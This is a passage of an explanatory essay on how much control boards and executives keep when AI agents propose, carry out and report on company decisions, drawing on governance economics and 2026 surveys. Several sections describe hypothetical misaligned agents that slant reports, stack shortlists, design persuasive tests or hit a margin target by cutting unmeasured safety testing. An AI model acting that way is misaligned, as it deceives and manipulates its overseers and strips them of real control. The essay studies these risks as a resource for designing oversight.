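# How much control executives and boards keep when AI agents set strategy and run operations

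## What executives and boards control, and what they hand to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions itself, such as ordering stock, setting prices or hiring staff. A chatbot can answer a chief executive's question about a competitor, whereas an agent with access to the company's mailboxes and purchasing system can also act on the answer. Ferreira and Li (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* that businesses already use agents for narrow jobs such as processing insurance claims and managing inventory. Businesses can also give agents parts of the core work of executives and directors, such as finding a market to enter, recommending a strategy and carrying it out. When they do, people keep the titles, the signatures and the legal responsibility. How much control those people keep is less clear and depends on which parts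 of a decision they have given away.

### Who decides what in a company

Shareholders own a large company but rarely run it. They elect a board of directors, which hires the chief executive, sets their pay and can fire them. The chief executive runs the business through layers of managers. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, describe what each layer typically controls. Shareholders vote on board members, auditors, mergers and new issues of stock. Nearly everything else goes to the board, which delegates most of it but keeps the right to approve major policies and monitor the results.

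Shareholders pass decisions down because they lack the knowledge to make them. Somebody with two hundred shares can't judge a factory lease, and the people who can are scattered through the organisation. Their knowledge is detailed and hard to pass on, so it's easier to let them decide. But managers are then spending other people's money. Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, list the familiar problems: self-dealing, low effort, perks, and growth that serves the manager more than the owner. Economists call the owner the principal, meaning the person or body for whom somebody else acts. The term applies equally well when an AI agent is the one acting.

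Fama and Jensen divide a decision into four steps: initiation (coming up with proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying them out) and monitoring (measuring how the people responsible performed and rewarding them accordingly). The same people usually initiate and implement, so Fama and Jensen call those two steps "decision management" and the other two "decision control". They argue that when the people making decisions don't bear most of the financial consequences, an organisation survives by giving management and control to different people. For example, a manager who wants a new plant proposes it and builds it, but someone else approves or rejects the proposal and later checks whether the plant earned back its cost. Auditors apply the same principle to clerical work, advising that a clerk who sends out bills should not also record the payments.

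They make a major exception for small firms in which the owner does everything. Nobody has to check the owner's decisions, because the owner bears the losses from bad ones.

### One decision, two ways of making it

Suppose a kitchen appliance maker is considering selling in Brazil. Its chief executive asks an AI chatbot to summarise import duties and rival brands. Her strategy team uses a chatbot in a similar way with sales data, then drafts three options: open a Brazilian subsidiary, license the brand to a local firm, or stay out. The directors debate the options and choose the licence. A manager negotiates it, and a year later the finance department reports how many ovens the licensee sold. People drafted the options, chose one, carried it out and measured the result. AI affected only the information used to draft the options, for better or worse.

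Now suppose the same company has handed the work to agents that follow tariffs, competitors and sales data in forty countries all year round. In March, one of them recommends Brazil, with a forecast, a budget and two alternatives that look plainly worse. The board approves the plan in twenty minutes. Other agents pick a distributor, agree terms, set prices and buy advertising, all within spending limits that the board has approved. Every month, an agent compiles a report for the directors on how Brazil is going. The board still ratifies decisions, but agents now initiate and implement them. Agents also do a good part of the monitoring, since the directors judge performance from figures that the agents collect.

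Many arrangements fall between these two, and a company can move through several of them without its directors voting on the change.

By Fama and Jensen's reasoning, the second arrangement should seem odd because it puts most of decision management and much of decision control in the same place. They expect that only where the decision-maker also owns the business, and an AI agent owns no shares and loses nothing if the ovens don't sell. Their theory is about people with interests of their own, so it arguably applies less to software, but separating the two roles also catches honest mistakes. If an agent overestimates Brazilian demand because it treats website visits as intentions to buy, and an agent using the same measure writes the monthly report, the report will repeat the error as evidence that the plan is working.

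When the consultancy BCG surveyed strategy departments, their practice was much closer to the first arrangement. Strategy leaders reported a consistent benefit from AI tools and agents only in market intelligence and research. They had seen no material improvement in acquisitions, partnerships or decisions about which businesses to own, though they expected gains across all their activities within two years.

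### What control consists of

In the second arrangement, everyone keeps their legal rights, and the board keeps formal authority, which is the recognised right to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over what the company ends up deciding. Directors who approve the only plan they could sensibly approve, based on figures they can't check, have formal authority but little real authority. This can happen without AI, and economists have modelled how real authority moves towards whoever has the information.

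The control that directors might lose includes at least four distinct abilities, and the Brazilian venture provides a concrete example of each.

Control includes the ability to know what is happening. Directors have this if they would learn that the distributor was failing from a source other than the agents that chose it. They also need to be able to choose among real alternatives, which requires that Mexico, or staying at home, be presented to them as an option they might actually choose. A board can refuse a plan if it can say no before the agents have committed the company, with consequences it can accept, and with enough time and understanding to find a reason for refusing. Finally, the board needs to be able to reverse a decision by leaving Brazil or putting people in charge there again, even though nobody on the staff has ever dealt with the distributor.

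Executives and boards can keep one of these abilities while losing another. A board might get excellent reports on a business that no employee could run by hand any more, or be able to shut the agents off but never learn that it should. Delegation therefore needs a separate test against each of the four abilities, because a good result on one is little evidence about the others.

### Why needing people matters

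If the agents do what people tell them, it isn't obvious why delegation should weaken any of this. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most general argument that it will. The title refers to people losing influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, without a sudden takeover.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the view that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, or choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought to function, so they must keep people reasonably willing and able to contribute. A government that lives on taxes and recruits its soldiers from the population has to care whether that population is educated and roughly content. Governments that live on oil revenue have less need to care, and Kulveit and colleagues see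 them as a hint of what happens when systems depend less on people.

When AI does the work better or more cheaply, institutions no longer depend on people to do it. People also lose some of their ability to steer institutions deliberately, because a strike has little force when the strikers aren't needed. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asked. Those who keep people in the work risk losing to competitors who don't, which gives them a motive to switch to AI. People also can't count on one part of society, such as the state, to repair another, such as the economy. If the state takes over the profits of AI and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on the state for their living, while the state no longer depends on their taxes.

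A company is steered in two ways. Shareholders and boards steer it deliberately, by voting, approving plans, and hiring and firing. The people who carry out those plans also steer it, because they notice problems and can object, stall, resign or call a director. Fama and Jensen rely on this when they argue that colleagues learn easily about one another's performance, and that a board judging its top managers seeks information from the managers below them. If agents replace the manager in São Paulo, the board loses someone who might have called to say that the distributor was bribing customs officers. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025), a survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG, found that 45% of organisations with extensive use of AI agents expected fewer layers of middle management, which is where such calls tend to come from.

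Applying this argument to individual companies extends it and needs some care, because Kulveit and colleagues write about whole societies. Their paper discusses companies only in short passages, on the pressure to delegate and on AI that makes hiring, investment and supplier decisions. It doesn't measure any company's loss of control, but it suggests tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems mainly make.

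Companies also seem to differ from societies in an important way. In a society, the people who lose influence are the ones the system is supposed to serve, whereas in a company the staff lose influence first, and the board might gain by it. A manager who can refuse a bad order can also ignore a good one or pad the expenses. Kulveit and colleagues grant a version of this for governments, where successfully controlled AI administrators would not take bribes or build their own power bases. Replacing managers with agents could therefore give directors more control than they had, provided they can see what the agents are doing and redirect them. The general argument doesn't establish whether they can, which is a factual question about the four abilities.

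### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

Figures on AI in business tend to conflate how much executives use AI for advice with how much authority they have given it to act.

The best evidence on AI use comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, most often to generate text. The executives themselves used it for an average of about an hour and a half a week. In a working week, 28% didn't use it at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, and only 7% used it for more than five hours. Chief executives used it more than finance chiefs and other senior executives. In Britain, average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year.

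An hour and a half of AI advice a week is modest, but time spent is a poor guide to influence. One question to a chatbot can settle which option a chief executive takes to the board, and the directors may never hear of it because, as Ferreira and Li stress, consulting AI is private and costs almost nothing. These numbers also don't measure how much authority executives have handed over. An executive may spend five hours a week with a chatbot without delegating any decisions, or never use AI personally but oversee a purchasing department that agents run.

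Ransbotham and colleagues surveyed 2,102 people in 116 countries in spring 2025. They found that 35% of organisations already used AI agents and another 44% planned to deploy them soon. Yet only 10% of respondents agreed that AI systems had decision-making authority, and 14% that AI worked independently of humans. Respondents expected those shares to rise to 35% and 39% within three years. In April 2026, Ferreira and Li still described agents that independently analyse complex business decisions as rare.

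Surveys from later in 2026 seem to disagree sharply about how far companies let agents act. In July, the payments trade publication PYMNTS found that all the wholesale firms, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction firms it surveyed let agents only look things up (*Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions*, 2026). IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives between April and June. Of these, 48% said that agents acted across workflows, and 75% that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action (EconoTimes, *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*, 2026). Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports that more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. But in a survey of 1,333 senior leaders by the technology services company TCS, only 10% of enterprises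 let agents execute decisions without human approval (Gadgets Magazine, *Executives Like AI's Productivity Boost*, 2026).

The highest figure for weighty decisions came in December from the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026), again with Oxford Economics. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% of 1,754 business and government leaders said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% had what EY considers full control, which is the ability to monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them.

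Much of the gap between 41% and 10% probably comes from differences in the questions. EY's 41% includes organisations where agents make some material decisions, even if a person must approve them first, while TCS asked about execution with no human approval. In Fama and Jensen's terms, a sizeable minority of companies had let agents help initiate decisions and sometimes help ratify them, while perhaps one in ten had stopped requiring human approval before implementation. EY's 6% is about whether organisations can know what agents are doing and take back authority. If it's roughly right, many organisations gave agents authority before they had the means to supervise how it was used.

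All of these percentages are rough. EY, IBM and TCS sell services to companies that are adopting AI, so they may benefit from finding that clients have a problem. It can also be hard to verify who answered a survey. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which impostors made up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups such as senior executives. They don't pay respondents in their own American and British panels, and they recruit by telephone to confirm each person's position. They also note that recent studies differ more than tenfold even in their estimates of how many companies use AI at all.

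Not every figure rose. The news site VentureBeat asked organisations with autonomous agents whether they let some changes to live software go through after automated tests, with no human review, or were building systems to allow it within a year. The share that said yes fell from 75% in July to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect who happened to reply, but it's a reason to doubt that companies only ever loosen their rules.

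## How authority moves to whoever has the information

Real authority can move to an AI agent even if the company never changes who has the formal right to decide. Aghion and Tirole (1997) built an economic model of how this happens in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They had human subordinates in mind, from division managers to doctoral students, but much of the model applies to any agent that knows more than its boss. In the model, each layer of a company has the right to overrule the one below but seldom does, because a boss who doesn't know the alternatives might replace the subordinate's choice with a worse one.

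### A boss, a subordinate and a choice of projects

A principal and an agent can carry out at most one of several projects, which look identical until somebody investigates them. Some are bad enough that neither party would choose blindly. The principal's favourite project earns her B. The agent's favourite, which he prefers perhaps because it helps his career or takes less work, earns her αB on average, where α is the congruence between them. In the simplest version, α is the probability that they have the same favourite, and the agent's project earns her nothing when they don't.

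Both investigate, at some cost in time and effort. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent learns it with probability e. Suppose she has kept formal authority. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, since approval earns her αB on average and refusal earns her zero. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

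EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where g(E) is what her own investigation costs her. The agent has real authority when he is informed and she isn't, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

She also chooses how hard to investigate. Her best choice satisfies

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

where g′(E) is the cost of raising E slightly. The left side is what she gains by knowing for herself instead of relying on the agent. If the agent nearly always has an answer, and nearly always wants what she wants, αe is close to one and that gain is close to zero. A better agent therefore leads her to investigate less. She still has the right to refuse, but without information she has no reason to use it.

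The human agent in the model also chooses his effort, and he works less if he expects the principal to overrule him. This gives her a second reason to hold back, and sometimes a reason to hand over formal authority altogether. An AI agent's chance of finding the answer, e, depends on its capability and access to data, so e can be treated as determined by technology.

### A worked example

Let B = 1 and g(E) = E²/2, so the chief executive's best effort is E = 1 − αe. At the kitchen appliance maker, she has an agent that succeeds half the time in working out which market to enter. She replaces it with one that succeeds 95% of the time. She believes congruence is 0.9 in both cases.

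| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent | Stronger agent, congruence misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the agent is informed (e) | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Congruence she believes in | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| True congruence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance she is informed (E) | 0.55 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| Chance the agent decides, (1 − E)e | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Her payoff | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.54 |

With the stronger agent, she investigates about a quarter as much as before, and the agent in effect decides four times out of five. She is also much better off. She investigates less without being deceived or lazy. Investigating as much as she used to would lower her payoff from 0.87 to 0.78.

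In the last column, she behaves exactly as in the middle column and approves just as many proposals, but only half of them are what she would have wanted, so her payoff is lower than with the weaker agent. If she had known the true congruence, she would have raised E to 0.525 and received 0.61, so the misjudgement lowers her payoff by about 0.07. With the weaker agent, the same misjudgement would have lowered it by 0.02. In this example the loss rises with the square of e, so misjudging an agent's aims does more harm as agents get more capable.

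Even so, 0.54 is slightly more than the 0.50 she would earn with no agent. This result depends on the generous assumption that she earns nothing from a project that suits only the agent, whereas a bad entry into Brazil could lose a lot of money. If such a project instead loses her 1 and she believes congruence is 0.9, she investigates somewhat more (E = 0.24) and expects a payoff of 0.79. If congruence is really 0.5, she gets 0.21, less than half of what she would have earned alone.

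Aghion and Tirole describe how an uninformed boss can still make some use of her formal authority when some projects are harmful. She can refuse to approve anything until the agent shows her evidence that rules out the loss-making project. This works only with what they call hard information, which she can verify without effort or expense once she receives it. A signed quote from a landlord is close to hard information, but a forecast of Brazilian oven sales in 2029 is soft and amounts to a suggestion.

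AI makes this distinction harder to apply. A polished forty-page analysis from an employee is some evidence that somebody did the work. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) classes unverified communication from an AI system as "cheap talk", the economists' term for messages that the sender gives up nothing to send. It adds that even output that would normally count as a costly signal, such as a working script, can be mixed with hallucinations and the mere appearance of competence. An executive who wants hard information from an agent has to ask for information she can check against another source.

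### Which sources of a subordinate's authority grow with AI

Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that give subordinates real authority while the boss keeps formal authority. AI greatly strengthens some of these conditions and makes others nearly irrelevant.

Overload probably grows the most. If a principal supervises m agents on separate tasks, she spreads her effort over all of them, and her best effort E on each now satisfies (1 − αe)B = g′(mE). If a chief executive supervises ten of the stronger agents, E falls from 0.145 to 0.0145 for each, and the agents decide about 94% of the time. Wages and other fixed costs limit how many human subordinates a principal takes on. Without such costs, the principal in the model would want infinitely many. AI agents aren't free, but adding one can cost far less than a salary.

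Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, reach a compatible result by modeling which tasks a firm gives to people and which to AI. In their model, the availability of AI can make it cheapest to have fewer layers of management, with more subordinates under each remaining manager. The result holds only if the firm can remove a layer without raising its costs, including the risk of errors, and they don't offer it as a forecast. They also don't model how much any manager can follow. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats that as an open design question and calls it crucial to establish how many AI agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

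Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who starts investigating only once a proposal arrives, while the opportunity is running out. Ignoring interest rates, she should approve without checking if α/(1 − α) is at least hT, where α is congruence, T is how many weeks the opportunity lasts, and h is the weekly rate at which her enquiries would initially produce an answer. If an answer takes her about a week, h = 1. With congruence of 0.5, she should then approve unchecked any opportunity that lasts a week or less. At 0.9 the limit is nine weeks, and at 0.99 it's nearly two years. Agents that find short-lived opportunities will therefore get many of them approved unchecked, and the more the principal trusts the agents, the longer an opportunity can last and still be approved this way.

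The paper's abstract also lists lenient rules, but no section is devoted to them. The closest arrangement in the model lets the agent act without prior approval and the principal stop the project later at a cost, so she steps in only when the stakes exceed that cost. A spending limit for purchasing agents works in much the same way, and raising it transfers authority to them even if nobody describes it that way.

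Good performance measurement also increases a subordinate's authority. A manager whose bonus depends on profit is more likely to propose what the owner wants, so the owner checks less. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s. Its headquarters ran the mature businesses through budgets and bonuses and gave them little attention, but involved itself closely in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. Bonuses don't motivate AI agents, but a company can still set an agent a numerical target, and will be tempted to leave the agent alone if its number looks good.

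Having several principals matters less. Ten directors who share the gains equally each have less reason to investigate than a single principal would, because the other nine also benefit from the work. In the worked example, the chance that at least one of them is informed about the stronger agent's proposal is roughly 12%, against 14.5% for a single principal who gets all the gains. This free-riding occurs with or without AI. One of the conditions, a boss's reputation for intervening only in important matters, seems not to apply to AI agents. Human bosses may cultivate that reputation so that subordinates keep making an effort, but an AI agent doesn't need the encouragement.

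AI can also help the principal. If it halves the cost of her investigations, her E in the worked example doubles to 0.29. The cost would have to fall by almost three quarters to bring E back to the 0.55 she had with the weaker agent. A drop that large is conceivable for checking whether a contract contains an unusual clause, but less plausible for finding out whether Brazilians will buy the ovens. The calculation also assumes that her tool doesn't miss the same things as the agent she's checking.

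### Asking for advice or handing over the decision

An executive could try to avoid the problem by having the agent report what it knows and making the decision herself. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared this with delegation and found that the principal usually does better by delegating to a better-informed agent, unless their conflict of interest is too large relative to her uncertainty.

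In a standard example, the right advertising budget for Brazil is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 million reais. A human manager knows the figure but always wants to spend 1 million more. If the chief executive sets the budget from his report, she knows he has a reason to exaggerate, so he can credibly tell her only whether the figure is above or below 3 million. She then spends 6.5 million if it is above and 1.5 million if it is below, and her average squared error is about 3.1. If she lets him set the budget, he always overspends by 1 million, for a squared error of 1. If he wanted to overspend by more than about 2.9 million, she would do better to ignore him and spend 5 million.

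Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off, unless her conflict of interest with the agent is extreme. This is a problem for the many companies that treat a human veto as the obvious safeguard. In some cases, he found, she should instead give control to an intermediary, an option companies may lose when they thin out middle management.

Real people don't follow this advice very closely. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports on a laboratory game between managers and workers, with three projects and four possible situations. Only the worker knew which situation had arisen. In three of them both players wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. Managers could hear from the worker and then decide, or let the worker choose from the projects they permitted. They often kept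 authority and relied on the worker's messages, and how well interests were aligned had no clear effect on that choice. When they delegated, they permitted fewer projects if conflict was more likely. Keeping authority worked better than the simplest theory predicts, because workers nearly always told the truth when interests matched and distorted their messages mainly when interests conflicted.

So executives may hold on to decisions longer than is optimal in the models. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof also cite experiments suggesting that people value authority for its own sake.

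How much of this carries over to AI depends on whether the agent slants its reports to get its way. If it reports the budget figure honestly when asked, Dessein's main reason for delegating disappears, and the executive can get the information and make the decision herself, though she would still be short of time. If training has left the agent inclined to get its own proposals accepted, a result from Aghion and Tirole becomes relevant. In their model, a subordinate gains from a better-informed boss only if he is more likely to like her choice than to find his own favourite option. With congruence of 0.9 in both directions, the weaker agent in the worked example (e = 0.5) would want its boss to know more, while the stronger one (e = 0.95) would prefer her to know less, even though the two agents differ only in capability.

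Delegating decisions to AI also gives people less reason to stay informed enough to offer a second opinion. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, study a principal who can give a decision to a human agent or to an AI. The AI's choices may be closer to what she wants, but the human will put less effort into learning about the options if the decision isn't his. When she needs that effort, she has a reason to leave the decision with him and even to invest less in making the AI reliable. A company that routinely follows its AI agents should expect its regional managers to stop studying their regions, and it may then have nobody who can tell whether the AI agents are right.

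### Where an AI agent differs from a subordinate

The human subordinate in these models has his own interests, and the principal knows roughly what they are, such as a division manager's wish for a bigger division. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that for AI, misalignment and drift take the place of rival interests, meaning that the agent has inherited or developed dispositions that diverge from the principal's aims. The paper adds that managers can correct a human subordinate's understanding in conversation, drawing on training and shared experience, but must spell out the reasons for a task to an AI agent in advance, in a form that people can inspect later.

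Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that Aghion and Tirole, and Dessein, assume the principal knows the agent's bias, and that this assumption is unrealistic for AI. The objection seems right. It bears directly on α, and the last column of the table shows why it matters.

Checking an agent's claims against the company's own records may achieve little. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) illustrates this with a risky medical treatment that helps 40% of patients. An AI system gets data on a characteristic that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and reports how the characteristic relates to the need for treatment. In the worst case, everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does. A misaligned system could report that two thirds of the larger group need it and nobody in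 the smaller group does. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the records, and the doctors treat the larger group, where nobody needs it, instead of the smaller one. A retailer that knows 40% of its new shops succeed would be in the same position if an agent told it which towns to choose.

Fudenberg and Liang deliberately use an extreme case, a misaligned system that is omniscient and hostile. Ordinary errors would be less well hidden. Even so, the example shows that matching historical totals is weak evidence that an agent's new recommendations are good.

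An agent's own statements about its confidence don't fill the gap either. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes that the weight a company gives to AI recommendations should rise and fall with externally validated evidence, with the remaining weight going to an independently validated alternative. In the paper's simulations, the adaptive policy did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but a simpler rule that retreated towards the alternative did better when the AI was persistently poor. The proposal requires the company to have another way to reach the decision, which the regional managers no longer provide because they have stopped studying their regions.

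Companies also have less power to raise congruence with AI agents than with employees. Aghion and Tirole mention recruitment, training, career paths and rules as ways to bring a subordinate's preferences closer to the principal's. With a commercial AI model, the vendor has already done much of the equivalent work. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) tested Meta's Llama model before and after alignment training, in which a vendor adjusts a model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm. The tests used 20 business scenarios with two options each, and also covered OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. After the training, Llama was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to, and GPT and Claude were at least comparably rigid. In separate ranking tasks, the training also changed which stakeholders Llama favoured.

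Some of that rigidity is useful because it also stops an executive from talking the model into something dangerous, and Park notes that safety and flexibility trade off. But a company that adopts such a model takes on priorities that it didn't choose, can't see directly and can change only within limits. Companies that host and train their own models are in a stronger position, but Park doesn't study them.

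Finally, unlike a human manager, the same model can run in forty countries at once. Forty human managers with congruence of 0.9 will make about four bad proposals per round, for different reasons. Forty copies of one model might have the same average, but if their errors come from a shared flaw, the company will have many good rounds and then one in which nearly every country gets a bad proposal. The expected payoff in the worked example stays the same, but a loss large enough to threaten the company becomes more likely. A second copy assigned to check the first may approve the same mistake. However, once somebody finds the flaw in one country, the company knows to look for it in the other thirty-nine, which is rarely true of human error.

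### If the agents want what the company wants

A shareholder might reasonably object that this loss of control isn't a problem. The chief executive with the stronger agent is better off by almost half. If congruence is 0.9, or 0.99, the control she gave up mostly led her to the same decisions more slowly. Few people think passengers should want more real authority over the pilot, and boards have always approved plans they couldn't fully assess.

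This argument is largely correct about profit, and the model supports it. The model even suggests that her formal authority isn't worth much. When congruence is 0.9, the right to overrule the stronger agent adds only about 0.009 to her payoff, after allowing for how she'd adjust her own effort. The same right is worth about 0.14 if congruence is 0.5 and she knows it. A company that trusts its agents will see little reason to maintain its ability to overrule them, even though it would need that ability if its trust were mistaken.

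Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if learning the agent's beliefs and values would lead her to adopt its ranking of every pair of options, which is a very demanding condition. Delegating particular kinds of decision is much easier to justify, and can be worthwhile even when the agent's values differ noticeably from hers, as when people use a financial adviser whose fees they resent. They add a complication that the passenger and pilot comparison leaves out. A capable agent may encounter different problems from the ones its principal would have faced, such as high-stakes automated negotiations, so a good record on her old problems may not carry over.

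Fudenberg and Liang reach a similar conclusion by assuming that nobody can tell whether the AI is aligned. In their model, the decision-maker limits the damage by restricting how much of the population the AI can affect. If only a quarter of patients need treatment, and the AI has information that separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause at most 1% to be treated wrongly. Letting the AI affect more people improves the best possible outcome but also worsens the worst. A company could apply this by letting an agent choose the market for one product line before it chooses for all of them.

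The high-congruence argument also depends on someone having measured congruence, which is much easier when the agent makes many decisions. Suppose the chief executive thoroughly investigates 20 of the agent's proposals, chosen at random. If congruence is 0.9, she should disagree with about two of them, and if it's 0.5, with about ten. These cases are hard to confuse, because an agent with congruence of 0.5 would produce four or fewer disagreements less than 1% of the time. At the rate she investigates in the worked example, 20 checks take about 140 proposals. A purchasing agent might generate that many in a morning, but a company that enters two new markets a year would need 70 years.

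For purchasing, pricing and similar work, a company can keep checking whether its trust in the agent is justified without much effort. It can't do this for the decisions boards mainly exist to make, because those are few, large and slow to show results. An executive who sets her effort one decision at a time, as the principal in the model does, will also check too little even where checking is easy, because she ignores what each check teaches her about the agent's next proposal.

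## How goals and options are set before a decision reaches the executive

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the projects already exist and each side knows what it wants from them. In a company, somebody first has to define the goal and list the options. An AI agent that does this work can influence a decision that someone else makes. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) observe in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives people see can shape a decision without having the right of final approval. They are writing about research teams, but the same applies to a board.

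### From a vague aim to three companies

Suppose the directors of the kitchen appliance maker want "a stronger position in southern Europe" and ask an agent to find a company to buy. The agent can't score that goal directly, so it chooses criteria it can score, such as sales growth, engineering and ease of integration, and gives each one a weight. The table below shows how three of its twenty candidates might score out of ten. In each of the last three columns, one criterion counts for half the total and the other two for a quarter each.

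| | Growth | Engineering | Integration | Total, growth counts half | Total, engineering counts half | Total, integration counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish discount brand | 9 | 4 | 6 | **7.0** | 5.75 | 6.25 |
| Italian family firm | 5 | 9 | 5 | 6.0 | **7.0** | 6.0 |
| Portuguese supplier | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 | **7.0** |

Each company ranks first under one of the weightings, and all three weightings are reasonable readings of what the directors asked for. The choice of weights, which can look like a technical detail, therefore decides which company wins. A cut-off can also decide the result, but less visibly. If the agent considers only companies with audited accounts in English, the Italian firm may never get a score.

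The agent then sends the chief executive a shortlist of three. Suppose the twenty companies would add 1 million dollars to annual profit, 2 million, and so on up to 20 million, and that she can value any company correctly once she sees it. If she saw all twenty, she would pick the one that would add 20 million. If the agent bought one at random, it would add 10.5 million on average. If the agent picked three at random and she chose among them, her choice would add 15.75 million on average, which is 5.25 million more than a random purchase.

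Her free choice is worth much less if the agent picks the three companies to steer her. To get her to choose the company worth 11 million, the agent can list it beside those worth 6 million and 4 million. She compares all three carefully and picks the one worth 11 million. The agent can do this with any company that has two worse ones to list beside it, so her choice rules out only the two worst of the twenty.

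Her right to refuse helps if she has something to compare the shortlist with. If she knows that opening her own Spanish subsidiary would add 8 million, the agent has to offer her an option worth at least 9 million. She also still controls what she pays and when, which can matter as much as which company she buys. The agent can skew the shortlist without scheming. If it has learned that boards approve quickly when one option clearly stands out, it may routinely supply two weak alternatives.

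### How an adviser presents risk

An agent can report a 70% chance that the Italian firm's engineers will stay after a takeover, or a 30% chance that they will leave. The figures are equivalent, but people often respond to them differently. Park counts framing and the choice of which options to present among the ways an AI system can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

An agent can also steer people who know what it is doing. Park cites Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), who studied a sender that can't lie but can choose which test to run. Suppose that 30 of every 100 acquisition targets are good purchases, and that directors approve any purchase that is at least 50% likely to be good. The agent designs a review that all 30 good companies pass, along with 30 of the 70 bad ones. Half of the 60 companies that pass are good, which meets the directors' threshold, so they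 approve all 60, twice as many as they should. They would do this even after reading the review's full specification, since they have no better information. To prevent this, they would have to choose the test themselves.

An experiment with executives suggests that AI advice can shift people's view of risk in a consistent direction. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes the study, which Harvard Business Review published. More than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent price chart for the chipmaker Nvidia and privately forecast its share price a month ahead. Some then discussed it in small groups, while others consulted ChatGPT alone. Those who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by about $2.20. The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the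 researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, while the peer groups' revisions had improved accuracy.

The finding on accuracy is weak because it depends on how Nvidia's share price moved in one month. The shift towards optimism is better evidence, and other research offers a plausible cause. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models put too much weight on a share's recent performance when they forecast returns, and that better prompts did little to stop it. A model that expects recent gains to continue will tend to make the risky option look safer, whoever asks. The version of ChatGPT in the executives' experiment also had no live market data, which most business tools now have.

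### Why a target drifts from the intention behind it

Holmström and Milgrom (1991) explained in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* why a measurable target can do harm even when it measures something valuable. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. A larger bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching clear writing. If the neglected tasks matter enough, the employer does better with a fixed salary and no bonus. Park lists prudence, fairness and safety margins among the qualities that are hard to measure and write into a contract.

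A similar problem arises with AI agents. An agent that compares thousands of plans by one number will tend to pick plans that score well on it, and some of those will score well because they sacrifice something the number doesn't measure. More computing power lets the agent find more plans of this kind.

Suppose the appliance maker tells an agent to raise its quarterly margin, which is profit as a percentage of sales. The company earns 10 million dollars on sales of 100 million, a margin of 10%. Toasters account for 20 million of those sales but only 1 million of the profit. If the agent drops them, it meets its target because the margin rises to 11.25%, but the company earns 1 million less. If the agent also stops endurance tests on oven doors, which cost 0.8 million a quarter, the margin reaches 12.25%. When the doors start failing two years later, nobody connects the failures with the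 margin target.

A capable model can probably infer that the directors didn't want this. Whether it acts on that inference depends on its training and on how the directors phrased the instruction, and people have some reason to phrase such instructions vaguely.

### Goals that spare people from asking

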